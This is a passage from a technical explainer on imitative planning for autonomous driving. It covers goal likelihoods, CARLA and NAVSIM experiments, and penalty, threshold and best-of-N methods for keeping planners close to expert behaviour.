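The simplest goals are sets of permitted end points. The goal likelihood is 1 if the plan ends in the set and 0 otherwise, so its logarithm is zero or minus infinity. Every plan that ends in the set, however unlikely, therefore scores higher than every plan that ends outside it.

A value of minus infinity has no slope for a gradient search to follow. Rhinehart and colleagues avoid this problem by using the bell curve for the last step. Once the earlier positions are fixed, the best end point is the permitted point with the highest density under that curve. They can calculate it directly, so the search needs to adjust only the earlier positions.

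For a line segment from a to b, the best end point is a + u(b − a), where

u = (b − a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − a) / (b − a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − a),

and any value of u below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. Here μ and Σ are the centre and covariance of the last bell curve. Take a segment from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and a perfectly round bell curve. If its centre is (4, 1), u is 0.4 and the plan ends at (4, 0). If its centre is (12, 1), u comes out at 1.2, the rule cuts it to 1, and the plan ends at (10, 0).

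A goal region works similarly. The best end point is μ if μ lies inside the region, and otherwise the best point on its edge. In the driving system, the region was a strip extending a metre to either side of the route. Every end point in the strip satisfies the goal equally well, so the choice among them depends only on the imitation prior. For the version with separate end points, the researchers added the car's current position to the set, because otherwise the planner could never have chosen to stop.

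A *Gaussian goal* is softer. It treats the waypoint g as a noisy reading of where the car should end up:

log p(G | s, φ) = −‖g − s_T‖² / 2ε − ln 2πε.

The last term is the same for every plan. The variance ε, in square metres, sets how quickly the score falls with distance from the waypoint. Filos and colleagues write ε² for the variance, so their ε is a standard deviation.

Conkey and Hermans (2020) argue in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* that a goal of this kind should express a belief about where the goal is. They represent a point goal as an infinitely narrow spike, a region as a uniform distribution, and a target known only through noisy sensors as a Gaussian. They object to the common practice of accepting any end point within a fixed distance of the target, because this tolerance does not distinguish errors in the goal from errors in the robot's position or movement.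 On their view, ε should reflect how wrong the satellite navigation might be.

In an imitative planner, though, ε also determines how much expert-likeness the planner will give up to get closer to the waypoint. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) sets that balance with a separate number, λ. It uses the same Bayesian product but raises the prior over trajectories to the power λ, which multiplies the prior's logarithm by λ. It then samples from the result instead of taking the maximum. For a planner that does take the maximum with a single Gaussian goal, doubling λ and doubling ε lead to the same choice.

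A user can combine Gaussian goals in two ways. Multiplying them favours plans that pass near every waypoint in a sequence, which lets the user control speed as well as position. At ten positions a second, successive waypoints a metre apart correspond to a speed of ten metres a second. Averaging them gives a *mixture*, which favours plans that end near any one of the waypoints. The nearest waypoint dominates the average, so a waypoint on an obstacle does little harm if there is a better one nearby.

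A user can also assign a cost c(s_t) to each position, for instance from a map of potholes. The method treats exp(−c) as a likelihood, so it subtracts the costs from the score, which is in nats. If driving over a pothole has a cost of 5, the planner will steer round it as long as the detour lowers the rest of the score by less than 5 nats.

| Goal | What it adds to the score | Can the imitation prior outweigh it? |
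|---|---|---|
| Fixed end points | 0 at a listed point, −∞ elsewhere | No, but the prior chooses among the points |
| Line segments | 0 on a segment, −∞ elsewhere | No, but the prior chooses the place along them |
| Region | 0 inside, −∞ outside | No, but the prior chooses the place inside |
| Gaussian waypoint | −(distance)² / 2ε | Yes, more easily with a large ε |
| Sequence of Gaussian waypoints | The sum of the separate penalties | Yes, but less easily as waypoints are added |
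| Mixture of Gaussian waypoints | Roughly the penalty for the nearest waypoint | Yes, more easily with a large ε |
| Added costs | −Σ c(s_t) | Yes, if the costs are finite |

When the prior cannot outweigh the goal, the planner will produce a plan even if every plan the goal permits is bad. The plan's low score can serve as a warning. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest stopping the car if no plan reaches a minimum score. In one test they set this minimum one standard deviation below the average score of plans to places the expert had reached.

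### A waypoint in the wrong lane

Suppose a faulty route planner puts a waypoint in the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres to the side of where the car would end up if it kept to its own lane. The imitative model assigns a log-likelihood of 100 nats to the lane-keeping plan and 92 nats to the plan that crosses over to the waypoint, so the crossing plan is about 3,000 times less likely. A Gaussian goal subtracts 3.5² / (2ε) = 12.25 / (2ε) from the lane-keeping plan's score for its distance from the waypoint, and nothing from the crossing plan's.

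| Goal variance ε | Keeping lane | Crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 − 12.25 = 87.75 | 92 | Cross |
| 0.77 | 100 − 7.95 = 92.05 | 92 | Nearly level |
| 4 | 100 − 1.53 = 98.47 | 92 | Keep lane |

The preferred plan changes when the distance penalty equals the 8-nat difference between the plans, at ε = 12.25 / 16, or about 0.77. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.88 metres. If an engineer sets the standard deviation to half a metre, the car will therefore follow this waypoint into oncoming traffic. When Rhinehart and colleagues tested waypoints on the wrong side of the road, they increased ε so that the imitation prior would outweigh the waypoints.

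Other kinds of goal change the result. If the waypoint is a fixed end point, the car crosses into the wrong lane regardless of the prior. If the last ten positions each have a waypoint in the wrong lane, the penalty for keeping lane is ten times as large, and ε must exceed about 7.7 before the car stays in its lane. If the goal is a mixture that also includes a waypoint at the end of the lane-keeping plan, both plans end on a waypoint and have the same goal likelihood, so keeping lane scores 8 nats higher at any ε.

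The example has only two serious candidates because the expert's density has two peaks, one for each lane, with little between them. Suppose instead that the log-density fell smoothly with the square of the distance from the car's own lane, dropping by the same 8 nats over 3.5 metres. At ε = 0.77, the best plan would then end 1.75 metres across, straddling the centre line. The model therefore needs to represent the expert's options separately. Otherwise, a soft goal can produce a compromise that no expert would choose.

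Only the differences between plans' scores affect which plan is chosen, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to which term has more influence. In the simulator, the goal likelihood of the chosen plans averaged −4 nats, against 104 for the imitation prior, and Rhinehart and colleagues conclude that the prior mostly dominates and the goal has a moderate influence. But in the example with ε at 0.5, the goal determines the choice even though the prior is around 100 and the goal penalty is 12.25.

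### Searching for the plan

The planner follows gradients to find a trajectory with a high L, much as a planner with a dynamics model does. One cycle of the driving system runs as follows.

1. A route planner finds a way to the destination on a road map and passes on the next few waypoints.
2. The imitative planner draws random noise and converts it into a trajectory with f.
3. It calculates L and the gradient of L with respect to the noise, then moves the noise a little in the direction that raises L. It repeats this until L stops improving.
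4. If it has planned from several random starts or to several waypoints, it keeps the plan with the highest L.
5. A low-level controller steers the car along the plan for a fixed number of steps.
6. The car takes a new observation and the cycle starts again.

The imitative model contains no steering angles or throttle settings, so the controller must calculate them. It picks a point some way along the plan and calculates the speed and heading needed to reach it. It then applies throttle or brake in proportion to the speed error and steers according to the heading error. This works only if the car can follow the plan. Plans with a high likelihood should usually be drivable, because every demonstration was a path that a car had driven, but the objective does not guarantee this.

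Step 3 adjusts the noise instead of the positions because the positions depend so strongly on one another. Suppose σ_t is 0.1 metres in every direction and the network's corrections stay the same. Pulling one point of a perfectly predicted path half a metre sideways also shifts the next two predictions, which extrapolate from it, and lowers the log-likelihood by 75 nats. Changing the first noise value by one unit lowers it by only half a nat, but turns the whole path slightly, so that it ends four metres to the side. In a real scene the corrections would pull the path back towards the lane, and resisting them would lower the log-likelihood further. Rhinehart and colleagues expected the search to work better in noise space for roughly this reason, but did not formally compare the two.

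The search adjusts the noise but scores the resulting trajectory by its density under the model, so the objective keeps the Jacobian term. If the planner used the density of the noise instead, it would always choose zero noise when there was no goal, even if another path had a higher density under the model.

Gradient ascent tends to find a nearby local maximum, so a search that starts from a left turn will probably end on a left turn. Several random starts reduce the risk of missing a higher-scoring plan. Even the highest-scoring plan may differ from a typical expert trajectory, which is one reason some later planners sample instead.

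Li, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared two ways of raising the likelihood, using their robot's flow without a separate goal term. One took ten gradient steps from a single sample, and the other drew 128 samples and kept the most likely. In simulation, the gradient-step method succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts to press a stapler, compared with 43 per cent for the best of 128. For lifting a pot, the figures were 80 and 59 per cent. Drawing many samples sometimes worked better on harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. Across 50 tasks, the gradient-step version averaged a success rate of 38 per cent, compared with 28 for a diffusion policy, but the two policies differ in too many ways to credit the whole gain to the likelihood.

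A car also has to plan quickly. Tigas, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Imitative Planning*, considered gradient search far too slow for a real vehicle. They grouped the expert's recorded trajectories into 128 clusters and kept the central path of each. At every planning step, the system scores these paths and picks the best, which they found was about 400 times faster than gradient search. But a fixed set of paths cannot adapt to an unusual road. In their later work on unfamiliar scenes, Filos and colleagues found that this method did noticeably worse than gradient search.

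### What a dynamics model leaves to the reward

Rhinehart and colleagues also built a conventional planner for comparison and trained its dynamics model on the same expert's driving. It tries five steering angles at each step, plans 20 steps ahead and keeps the 50 partial paths closest to the waypoint. A path's total penalty is its final distance from the waypoint, plus penalties for acceleration and for every position close to an obstacle. The obstacle penalty is 1.5 for a position less than a metre away and 0.75 for one between one and two metres away.

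This cost has no term for lanes. Given the faulty waypoint and an empty road, the plan that keeps its lane has a distance cost of 3.5, and the plan that crosses into the oncoming lane has a distance cost of zero. The planner will cross unless the extra acceleration adds more than 3.5 to the cost. An engineer could add a penalty for entering the oncoming lane, but would then need an exception for passing a parked van.

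The recordings contained the expert's lane-keeping all along, but the dynamics model discards it. If π_E(a | s) is the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, then

q(s′ | s) = ∫ π_E(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) da,

leaving the scene out for brevity. The imitative density on the left combines what the expert tends to do with what happens next. A dynamics model learns only the second factor, p(s′ | s, a), which takes the action as given.

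*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change-of-variables mathematics to predict the next camera image from past images and actions. The model gives exact likelihoods, but its planner chooses plans using only predicted reward or distance to a goal. This works very well when the reward is easy to write. In the game Flappy Bird, where the player must stay airborne and pass between pipes, the planner reached the 100-pipe limit in all ten test games. A dynamics model can also learn from failures, and for a robot-arm task this one was trained on successful and unsuccessful attempts together. An imitative model trained on both would learn to treat the failures as expert behaviour.

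Expert data can also guide a search without being part of the score. Yang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Actions*, train a model to predict how an expert would continue a sequence of actions, and start the cross-entropy method from that prediction. A separate world model then scores 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds by their predicted distance from the goal. Average success across five simulated tasks was 87 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary planner of LeWM, an existing world model, which suggests that a good starting point helps considerably. With the faulty waypoint, however, such a planner would start in the proper lane but favour candidates closer to the waypoint in every round, and its score has no term to stop it from crossing the line.

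## What driving experiments showed

In the final version of their paper, published in 2020, Rhinehart and colleagues reported how the likelihood planner drove in CARLA, a simulator with streets, traffic lights and other vehicles. Driving planners have changed a great deal since then, but the tests are still useful because they compare two planners on the same kind of task, one that scores plans by how likely an expert is to drive them and one that minimises a hand-written cost function.

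The expert was CARLA's autopilot program. The team ran it in one town, Town01, for more than 900 episodes of 100 seconds each, about 25 hours, with 100 other vehicles on the roads. They trained the imitative model on about 60,700 scenes from these recordings, then tested both planners in Town01 and a second town, Town02, with and without traffic.

Each drive started at a random position, and the car had to reach the road location furthest from there. A drive counted as a success if the car arrived without a collision. The team recorded red-light violations and time in the wrong lane separately. CARLA supplied the car's exact position and the state of the lights, so the tests did not cover errors in locating the car or detecting the state of the lights.

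### The right destination in the wrong lane

The likelihood planner's results below are for a mixture of Gaussian waypoints.

| Test | Planner | Success | Red lights run | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, no traffic | Reward-based | 96% | 78% | 14.3% |
| Town01, no traffic | Likelihood | 96% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Town02, no traffic | Reward-based | 96% | 73% | 19.6% |
| Town02, no traffic | Likelihood | 96% | 0% | 0.03% |
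| Town01, traffic | Reward-based | 64% | 72% | 11.1% |
| Town01, traffic | Likelihood | 92% | 6.3% | 0.04% |
| Town02, traffic | Reward-based | 48% | 54% | 20.6% |
| Town02, traffic | Likelihood | 100% | 12% | 0.11% |

Without traffic, the two planners had the same success rate. But the reward-based planner spent between a seventh and a fifth of its time in the wrong lane and ran about three quarters of the red lights. On an empty road these faults rarely cause a collision, so they hardly affect the success rate.

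With traffic, the reward-based planner's success rate fell to 64 and 48 per cent. Rhinehart and colleagues traced most of its failures to its assumption that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity and its inability to detect lanes in the lidar data. It sometimes drifted into the opposite lane without predicting that an oncoming vehicle would block its way.

As in the earlier example of cutting a corner, the written cost function left out something people care about. The test without traffic is evidence that demonstrations can supply such preferences. It is much weaker evidence about model exploitation, because the team did not report how far predicted and actual trajectories differed.

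Nearly all of the team's own success rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 drives per condition. If so, the difference between 92 and 100 per cent is only two drives. The differences in wrong-lane time are far too large to be due to chance, even with that few drives.

The form of the goal also strongly affected behaviour at red lights. With fixed end points and no traffic, the likelihood planner reached every destination but ran about half of the red lights. A plan had to end exactly on a listed point, and there was probably often no suitable point just before the stop line. The Gaussian mixture used waypoints two metres apart and did not require the plan to end on one, so stopping at the line incurred little penalty. In both cases the imitation prior included the autopilot's tendency to stop, but a rigid goal could override it.

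The team also tried a route planner that reacted to traffic lights. At a red light it removed all waypoints more than five metres ahead, and at a green light it removed the nearer ones. In runs with goal regions and traffic, this cut red-light running from 56 to 2.8 per cent in Town01 and from 54 to 4 per cent in Town02. Much of that reduction was due to the hand-written rule for removing waypoints.

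Imitation without planning did worse. The team trained another network on the same recordings to predict the next point the car should steer towards. It ran no red lights, but it had trouble at corners, spent about 12 per cent of its time off the road, and succeeded in only 17 and 36 per cent of drives with traffic. The best of five earlier imitation systems had scored 92 per cent in Town01 and 66 per cent in Town02. Those systems drove from camera images, often on shorter routes, so the results are only roughly comparable.

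### Misplaced waypoints

Three further tests checked whether the imitation prior would keep the car within demonstrated behaviour when the goal was wrong. The first two used ten drives in each town, and the likelihood planner completed all of them when the waypoints were correct.

In the first test, half of the waypoints were decoys, which the team made by copying the other half and shifting the copies at random with a standard deviation of eight metres. Success fell to 70 per cent in Town01 and 50 per cent in Town02. The planner sometimes failed because a decoy landed on a different but valid road at a junction. An expert might well drive there, so the imitation prior does not penalise that route.

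In the second test, every waypoint was on the wrong side of the road. The car still succeeded in all ten drives in Town01 and seven of ten in Town02. It spent only 0.34 per cent of its time in the wrong lane in Town01 and 3.16 per cent in Town02. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent, so the difference in success rates between the towns is uncertain.

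These results depend on the larger goal variance ε that the team chose for this test. The team tuned ε separately for the main tests, the misplaced waypoints and the potholes described below, multiplying or dividing it by five whenever one term dominated too often. The results therefore show that a suitable balance existed for each problem, but not that one setting could handle all three. A car on the road would also get no warning that its route planner was about to fail.

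The third test used goal regions eight metres wide, which always included part of the wrong lane and some ground off the road. The car succeeded in 48 per cent of drives in Town01 with traffic, compared with 84 per cent for the usual two-metre strip. A wider region constrains the plan less, so the plan depends more on the imitation prior.

### Recognising a bad plan

The planner's score can also serve as a warning. Rhinehart and colleagues planned to three kinds of waypoint in 1,650 new scenes and flagged every plan that scored below the minimum described earlier. They flagged 10.6 per cent of plans to places the expert had reached, 26.2 per cent of plans to points 20 metres ahead on the route, and 97.5 per cent of plans to the same points shifted 2.5 metres off the road.

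From these figures they calculated a *recall* of 97.5 per cent, the share of bad plans that the test catches, and a *precision* of 90.2 per cent, the share of flagged plans that are really bad. The precision assumes that half of all waypoints are bad and that the good ones are places the expert reached:

97.5 / (97.5 + 10.6) = 90.2 per cent.

If only one waypoint in a hundred were bad, 8.5 per cent of the same test's warnings would be correct. With the points 20 metres ahead as the good waypoints, the figure would be under 4 per cent. The scores clearly separate the road from its surroundings, but a car that stopped at every warning would usually stop unnecessarily.

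### Potholes

None of the demonstrations involved avoiding potholes. The team placed simulated ones on the right-hand side of the lane and added a penalty for driving over them, without retraining the model.

| | Town01, no pothole cost | Town01, with cost | Town02, no pothole cost | Town02, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes hit | 177 of 230 | 10 of 230 | 82 of 154 | 35 of 154 |
| Success | 100% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
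| Time in wrong lane | 0% | 1.53% | 0.41% | 1.53% |

The car avoided most of the potholes by driving nearer the centre line and occasionally crossing it, which is the kind of flexibility the method is meant to provide. But four of the twenty drives failed, where none had before. With ten drives per town, the size of the drop is uncertain, but one would expect a drop when a new penalty pushes the car away from the positions its expert normally took.

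### What the comparison leaves open

The reward-based planner was not a strong competitor. The team wrote it themselves because they knew of no earlier one for CARLA. Its cost function did not account for lanes or traffic lights, and its search kept the throttle constant, so it could not plan to brake for a light.

The two planners also differed in their networks, their search methods and how far ahead they looked. Rhinehart and colleagues did not report a run that removed only the likelihood term from the likelihood planner, and they did not add a lane penalty to the reward-based planner. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from scoring plans by likelihood, or whether a better cost function would have let the reward-based planner match the likelihood planner.

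Both planners received the same lidar data, and neither received lane locations. The comparison supports the conclusion that the imitative model learned where on the road a car should be from the autopilot's trajectories.

### Imitation scores in current planners

Many recent driving planners combine an imitation score with scores for specific rules. Researchers often compare them on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. The planner receives sensor data and a navigation command and proposes a path for the next four seconds. NAVSIM then simulates the car following that path, and the planner cannot revise it along the way. The other traffic moves as it did in the recording and does not react to the car.

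*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) sets out the first version of the benchmark's score, called PDMS:

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. EP measures progress, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero overall, however well it does otherwise. This version gives no weight to driving in the wrong direction and has no term for red lights. The second version, EPDMS, adds both, along with lane keeping.

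Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, presented the planner that won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge. They grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into as many as 8,192 clusters and used the centres as candidate plans, much as Tigas and colleagues had done with 128. For every candidate, the network predicts an imitation score S_im and a score for each part of PDMS. The planner picks the candidate with the highest value of

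w₁ ln S_im + w₂ ln S_NC + w₃ ln S_DAC + w₄ ln(5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP).

The sum has the same form as the imitation prior plus a goal likelihood, except that each term has its own weight. S_im is a probability distribution over the fixed candidates instead of a density over all possible paths. During training, the target for candidate i is proportional to exp(−d_i²), where d_i is its distance from the human driver's path, so candidates close to that path also get some probability.

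The imitation score has the smallest weight, w₁. Among the many combinations the team tried, the best values were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for w₁, 0.1 to 1 for w₂ and w₃, and 1 to 10 for w₄. If w₁ is 0.05 and w₂ is 0.5, a candidate that is a hundred times less likely under the imitation score loses 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. It would lose the same amount if its predicted score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.90 to 0.57. With these weights, the imitation score mostly affects the choice between candidates that have similar scores under the rules.

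Later planners have kept this structure and added to it. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts what the scene will look like from above if the car follows each candidate, and uses that prediction to calculate the scores. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a score for obeying the navigation command.

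*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li et al., 2025) added scores for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans, because the planner sometimes broke traffic rules, strayed from the centre of the lane or swerved as its plan changed. The imitation score had not prevented these faults, perhaps because its weight was small. With a small image network, the new scores raised compliance with the driving direction from 97.5 to 98.9 per cent and EPDMS from 79.5 to 80.6.

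### How much the imitation score contributes

The simplest way to measure what one part of a system contributes is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove or replace that part and rerun the test. The Hydra-MDP ablations mainly measure the effect of the rule scores. In the 2024 tests, a planner that used only imitation scored 80.9 PDMS. Adding the rule scores raised this to 83.0, and adjusting the weights raised it to 85.7. Most of the gain came from the score for staying on drivable ground, which rose from 89.1 to 96.1. In *Hydra-MDP++*, adjusting the weights raised PDMS from 85.0 to 86.5.

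These results show that imitation alone was not enough, but they do not show what would happen without it. They also favour the rule scores, because the network learns to predict the same quantities that the benchmark measures. If human drivers do something well that PDMS does not measure, it cannot improve the result.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, came closer to isolating the effect of imitation. Their planner, ZTRS, also predicts rule scores, but it replaces the imitation score with a preference learned from rule-based rewards. In one ablation, they trained this preference on human paths instead. *DriveZero* (2026) similarly compares training a planner on human paths with training it on the paths of a driver trained by reinforcement learning.

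| Comparison | With human imitation | With reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| ZTRS, same planner with a different target, ordinary scenes (EPDMS) | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| GTRS-Dense against ZTRS, harder scenes (EPDMS) | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| DriveZero, different training paths, ordinary scenes (PDMS) | 93.92 | 93.61 |

On ordinary scenes, imitating human driving worked slightly better in both studies. In the ZTRS ablation, the imitation-trained version scored higher on avoiding collisions (98.5 against 97.8) and progress (88.5 against 84.1), while the reward-trained version scored higher on staying on drivable ground (99.4 against 98.7) and driving direction (99.8 against 98.9). Imitation's overall lead was small, at 0.9 points, but two runs of the reward-trained version from different random starting points differed by only 0.2.

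ZTRS also tested imitating the candidate with the highest rule score in each scene. This scored only 76.7, and successive plans were very inconsistent. According to the paper, many different candidates can have a high score, so the single best one is a poor target to imitate. The human path is a useful target partly because people drive consistently from one moment to the next.

The harder scenes, called Navhard, include synthetic continuations unlike the training data. On these scenes, ZTRS beat GTRS-Dense, a planner that does use human imitation, by 3.8 points with the same image network, though the two systems also differ in other ways. Part of ZTRS's lead came from considering only 8,192 of its 16,384 candidates at test time. With all of them, it scored 43.4 and led by 1.7 points.

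Even ZTRS still relies on human driving. Its candidates are the centres of clusters of recorded trajectories, so every plan it can choose is similar in shape to something a driver did, though perhaps in a different scene. The ablation changes how the planner ranks the candidates, but not which candidates it can choose from.

Reward-based training produces a driver that can show which path it would take to a different destination. More human recordings of the same kind cannot easily provide this, because each contains only the path the driver took. When *DriveZero* added the reinforcement-learned driver's paths for changed goals, its score rose from 93.61 to 94.41, above that of the version trained on human paths.

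*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) lists the human driver at 94.8 PDMS, with almost all of the lost points due to slower progress. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5 for its planner. A planner can therefore outscore the human driver by making faster progress, so at this level a higher score no longer means closer agreement with the demonstrations.

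### Adding candidates

A larger set of candidates helps when researchers train the scoring network on it. As Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) increased Hydra-MDP's set from 1,024 candidates to 16,384 in *SparseDriveV2*, EPDMS rose steadily from 85.0 to 87.4. Their own planner combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, giving about 262,000 candidates. To save time, it scores shapes and speeds separately and examines only the best combinations in detail. It reached 92.0 PDMS.

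The result reverses when the scoring network stays the same and the new candidates are unfamiliar to it. Rao and colleagues took the 64 best candidates from each of six planners and added 960 more. For Hydra-MDP, the best available plan improved by 0.49 points, but the plan chosen by a single scorer got worse by 1.75. Likewise, for the other five planners, the best available plan improved but the chosen plan lost between 1.49 and 1.89 points. The extra candidates gave the scorer more chances to overrate a bad plan. Choosing with two scorers recovered between 1.45 and 2.34 points.

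Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used learned scorers to guide a search with the cross-entropy method. Scorers trained on a fixed set of candidates were accurate on that set but much worse elsewhere, and searching with them lowered the benchmark score. The team therefore used a scorer trained on freely generated paths, started the search at the original planner's choice and subtracted a penalty for moving away from it:

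0.5 × ‖u − u_base‖²,

where u is the sequence of accelerations and turning rates, and u_base is the sequence for the original plan. With a further penalty for discomfort, the method raised Hydra-MDP from 90.9 to 91.7 PDMS on ordinary scenes and from 40.9 to 49.7 EPDMS on Navhard. The first penalty measures distance from one plan instead of likelihood under an expert, so it also discourages a switch to a quite different manoeuvre that an expert would have been just as likely to choose.

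## Penalising, limiting or sampling plans

The driving planners described so far penalise unfamiliar plans, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh the penalty. A designer could instead forbid every plan whose probability density under an imitative model of the expert is below a minimum, or let the planner choose only among plans sampled from that model. All three methods can use the same model, but they differ greatly in how well they protect against a rare disaster.

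### Penalties and thresholds

Write R(s) for the predicted reward of plan s, and let the planner maximise

R(s) + β log q(s | φ),

where β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of log-likelihood. Rhinehart and colleagues' objective is the case in which R is the log of the goal likelihood and β is 1. A plan that is d nats less likely than another wins if its reward is more than βd higher. If rewards have no upper limit, some reward is high enough to make the planner choose even an absurdly unlikely plan.

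The faulty waypoint shows how this can happen. With a goal variance of 4, the car kept its lane when the waypoint was 3.5 metres to the side. If the waypoint were 35 metres to the side, in a lake, the penalty for staying in the lane would be 35² / 8, or 153 nats. The planner would then drive into the lake unless the log-likelihood of doing so was more than 153 nats lower than that of staying in the lane. The penalty for staying on the road increases with the error in the waypoint.

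If the reward is capped so that no two plans can differ in reward by more than B, the planner never picks a plan whose log-probability is more than B/β nats below that of the most likely plan.

A density threshold sets such a limit directly. The planner maximises R(s) among the plans for which

log q(s | φ) ≥ c,

and no reward can make up for a density below c. Above c, though, likelihood stops counting. The planner takes the plan with the highest predicted reward even if it only just passes, and can still exploit any errors in the reward or dynamics model among the plans that remain.

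### Likely plans and typical plans

It is hard to choose c well, because an expert's ordinary plans can have a far lower density than the most likely plan.

The driving system's imitative model turns 80 random numbers into a trajectory, two for each of its 40 steps. Suppose for simplicity that the spread at each step is the same on every path. The log-density of a trajectory is then a constant minus

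½(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₈₀²),

where the z's are the random numbers. It is highest when they are all zero. But the square of a draw from a standard bell curve averages 1, so a typical sample lies about 40 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of 6.3 nats. Fewer than one sample in a trillion comes within 10 nats of the peak. Any one of the numbers is more likely to be near zero than near any other value, but all 80 are almost never near zero together.

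In driving, the most likely plan is probably harmless, since it is an unusually smooth drive along the lane. The most likely plan is more dangerous when the expert does something important only now and then. Suppose drivers hold their speed on a long descent by braking at random in one step out of ten. The most likely sequence of 40 steps, with a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 per cent, contains no braking, although a typical driver brakes about four times. A planner that maximised likelihood would therefore not brake, and the car would keep gaining speed. A model that takes the car's speed into account would reduce the problem, because its probability of braking would rise as the car sped up.

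A threshold has to admit the expert's ordinary plans. In the example with 80 numbers, c must be 56 nats below the peak to admit 99 per cent of them. Suppose that one expert drive in a million ends in disaster, and that the disastrous drives form a separate cluster of the same shape as the good ones. The centre of that cluster is only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, below the main peak. It is about 26 nats above a typical good plan, so it passes the threshold easily, and the planner will choose the disaster every time if the reward favours it.

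A plan's density also depends on the variables used to describe it. Suppose the median speed on a road is 10 metres per second, and the logarithm of speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The density of speed peaks at 9.1 metres per second, but the density of pace, in seconds per metre, peaks at a value equivalent to 10.9 metres per second. Converting speed to pace stretches some parts of the scale more than others, unlike converting metres to centimetres, so it can change which plan is most likely and which plans pass a threshold.

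The stretching affects two densities for the same plan equally, so their ratio does not change. This favours methods that limit how much more often the planner produces a plan than the expert would.

### Picking the best of N samples

The simplest of these methods draws N plans from the imitative model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Let p be the model's probability for some set of plans, such as all those that end in a crash. The planner can pick one of these plans only if at least one draw falls in the set. The probability of that is

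1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np.

If p is one in a million and N is 100, the planner's chance of crashing is at most one in 10,000 per decision, however much the reward model overrates crashing. The bound depends on the imitative model, so it doesn't help if that model makes crashes too likely.

The drawback of sampling is that it is a weak search method. If only one plan in a million achieves the task, 100 draws will almost never include it. A million draws would include it 63 per cent of the time, but the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster would also rise to 63 per cent. Sampling is just as likely to include a bad plan as an equally rare good one, so only the reward can distinguish between them.

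In *Model-Based Offline Planning*, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2021) built a looser version of this scheme, called MBOP. It uses only recorded data to train three kinds of network: a dynamics model that also predicts reward, a cloned policy, and a value function that estimates the reward after the plan ends. To build a plan, it repeatedly takes the cloned policy's action, adds random noise, blends in a fifth of the previous plan's action and predicts the next state. It makes 100 such plans per decision for Cartpole and 1,000 for a simulated four-legged robot. It then averages them, giving a plan with predicted return R_n a weight proportional to exp(κR_n), and executes the first action of the average. As κ increases, the result moves from the plain average towards the plan with the highest predicted return.

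The bound for the best of N samples does not strictly apply to MBOP, because MBOP adds noise to actions and averages them. Both steps can produce actions that the cloned policy would never take. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn gives a path straight ahead. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold acknowledge that the method does worse on data that mix several ways of acting.

Their ablation shows how much the cloned policy contributes:

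| Task and recorded steps | Cloned policy alone | Planner without the cloned policy | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 5,000 | 229 | 606 | 803 |
| Cartpole, 25,000 | 351 | 464 | 792 |
| Cartpole, 100,000 | 567 | 832 | 834 |
| Four-legged robot, 5,000 | 796 | 562 | 974 |

Five thousand steps are about 50 seconds of Cartpole. The cloned policy helped most when data were scarce, probably because the dynamics model then had more errors to exploit. With 100,000 steps, it made no difference on Cartpole. When the task changed, the four-legged robot could head in new directions without retraining, but the cloned policy and the value function still biased it towards moving forwards.

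Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that sampling so close to a cloned policy is too restrictive, because a dynamics model may be accurate even for actions that the data rarely contain. Their planner, MOPP, widens the policy's spread, draws several actions at each step and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It then discards every plan that contains an uncertain step. The measure of uncertainty is

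disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖²,

the largest squared difference between the predictions of any two dynamics models in an ensemble. A plan survives if this stays below a threshold L at every step.

MOPP's threshold on disagreement between models gives a different kind of protection from a threshold on density. If every model correctly predicts that a swerve will take the car into the oncoming lane, MOPP keeps the swerve. If fewer than a fifth of the plans fall within the threshold, MOPP restores those with the least total disagreement until it has a fifth.

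Zhan and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated walker. Moderately wider sampling improved its returns. Widening it too far produced so many bad plans that pruning no longer worked, since the planner had to keep a fifth of all plans. A pruning threshold of 2 did better than 0.1, which was too strict, or 10, which was too lax. On recordings from a mixture of mediocre and expert controllers, MOPP scored 92.9 for the walker and 95.4 for a one-legged hopper, compared with 70.2 and 55.1 for MBOP. On recordings from the mediocre hopper controller alone, MOPP scored 31.8 and MBOP scored 48.8. The two planners also use different network designs, so these differences cannot be attributed to pruning alone.

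### Quantilizers

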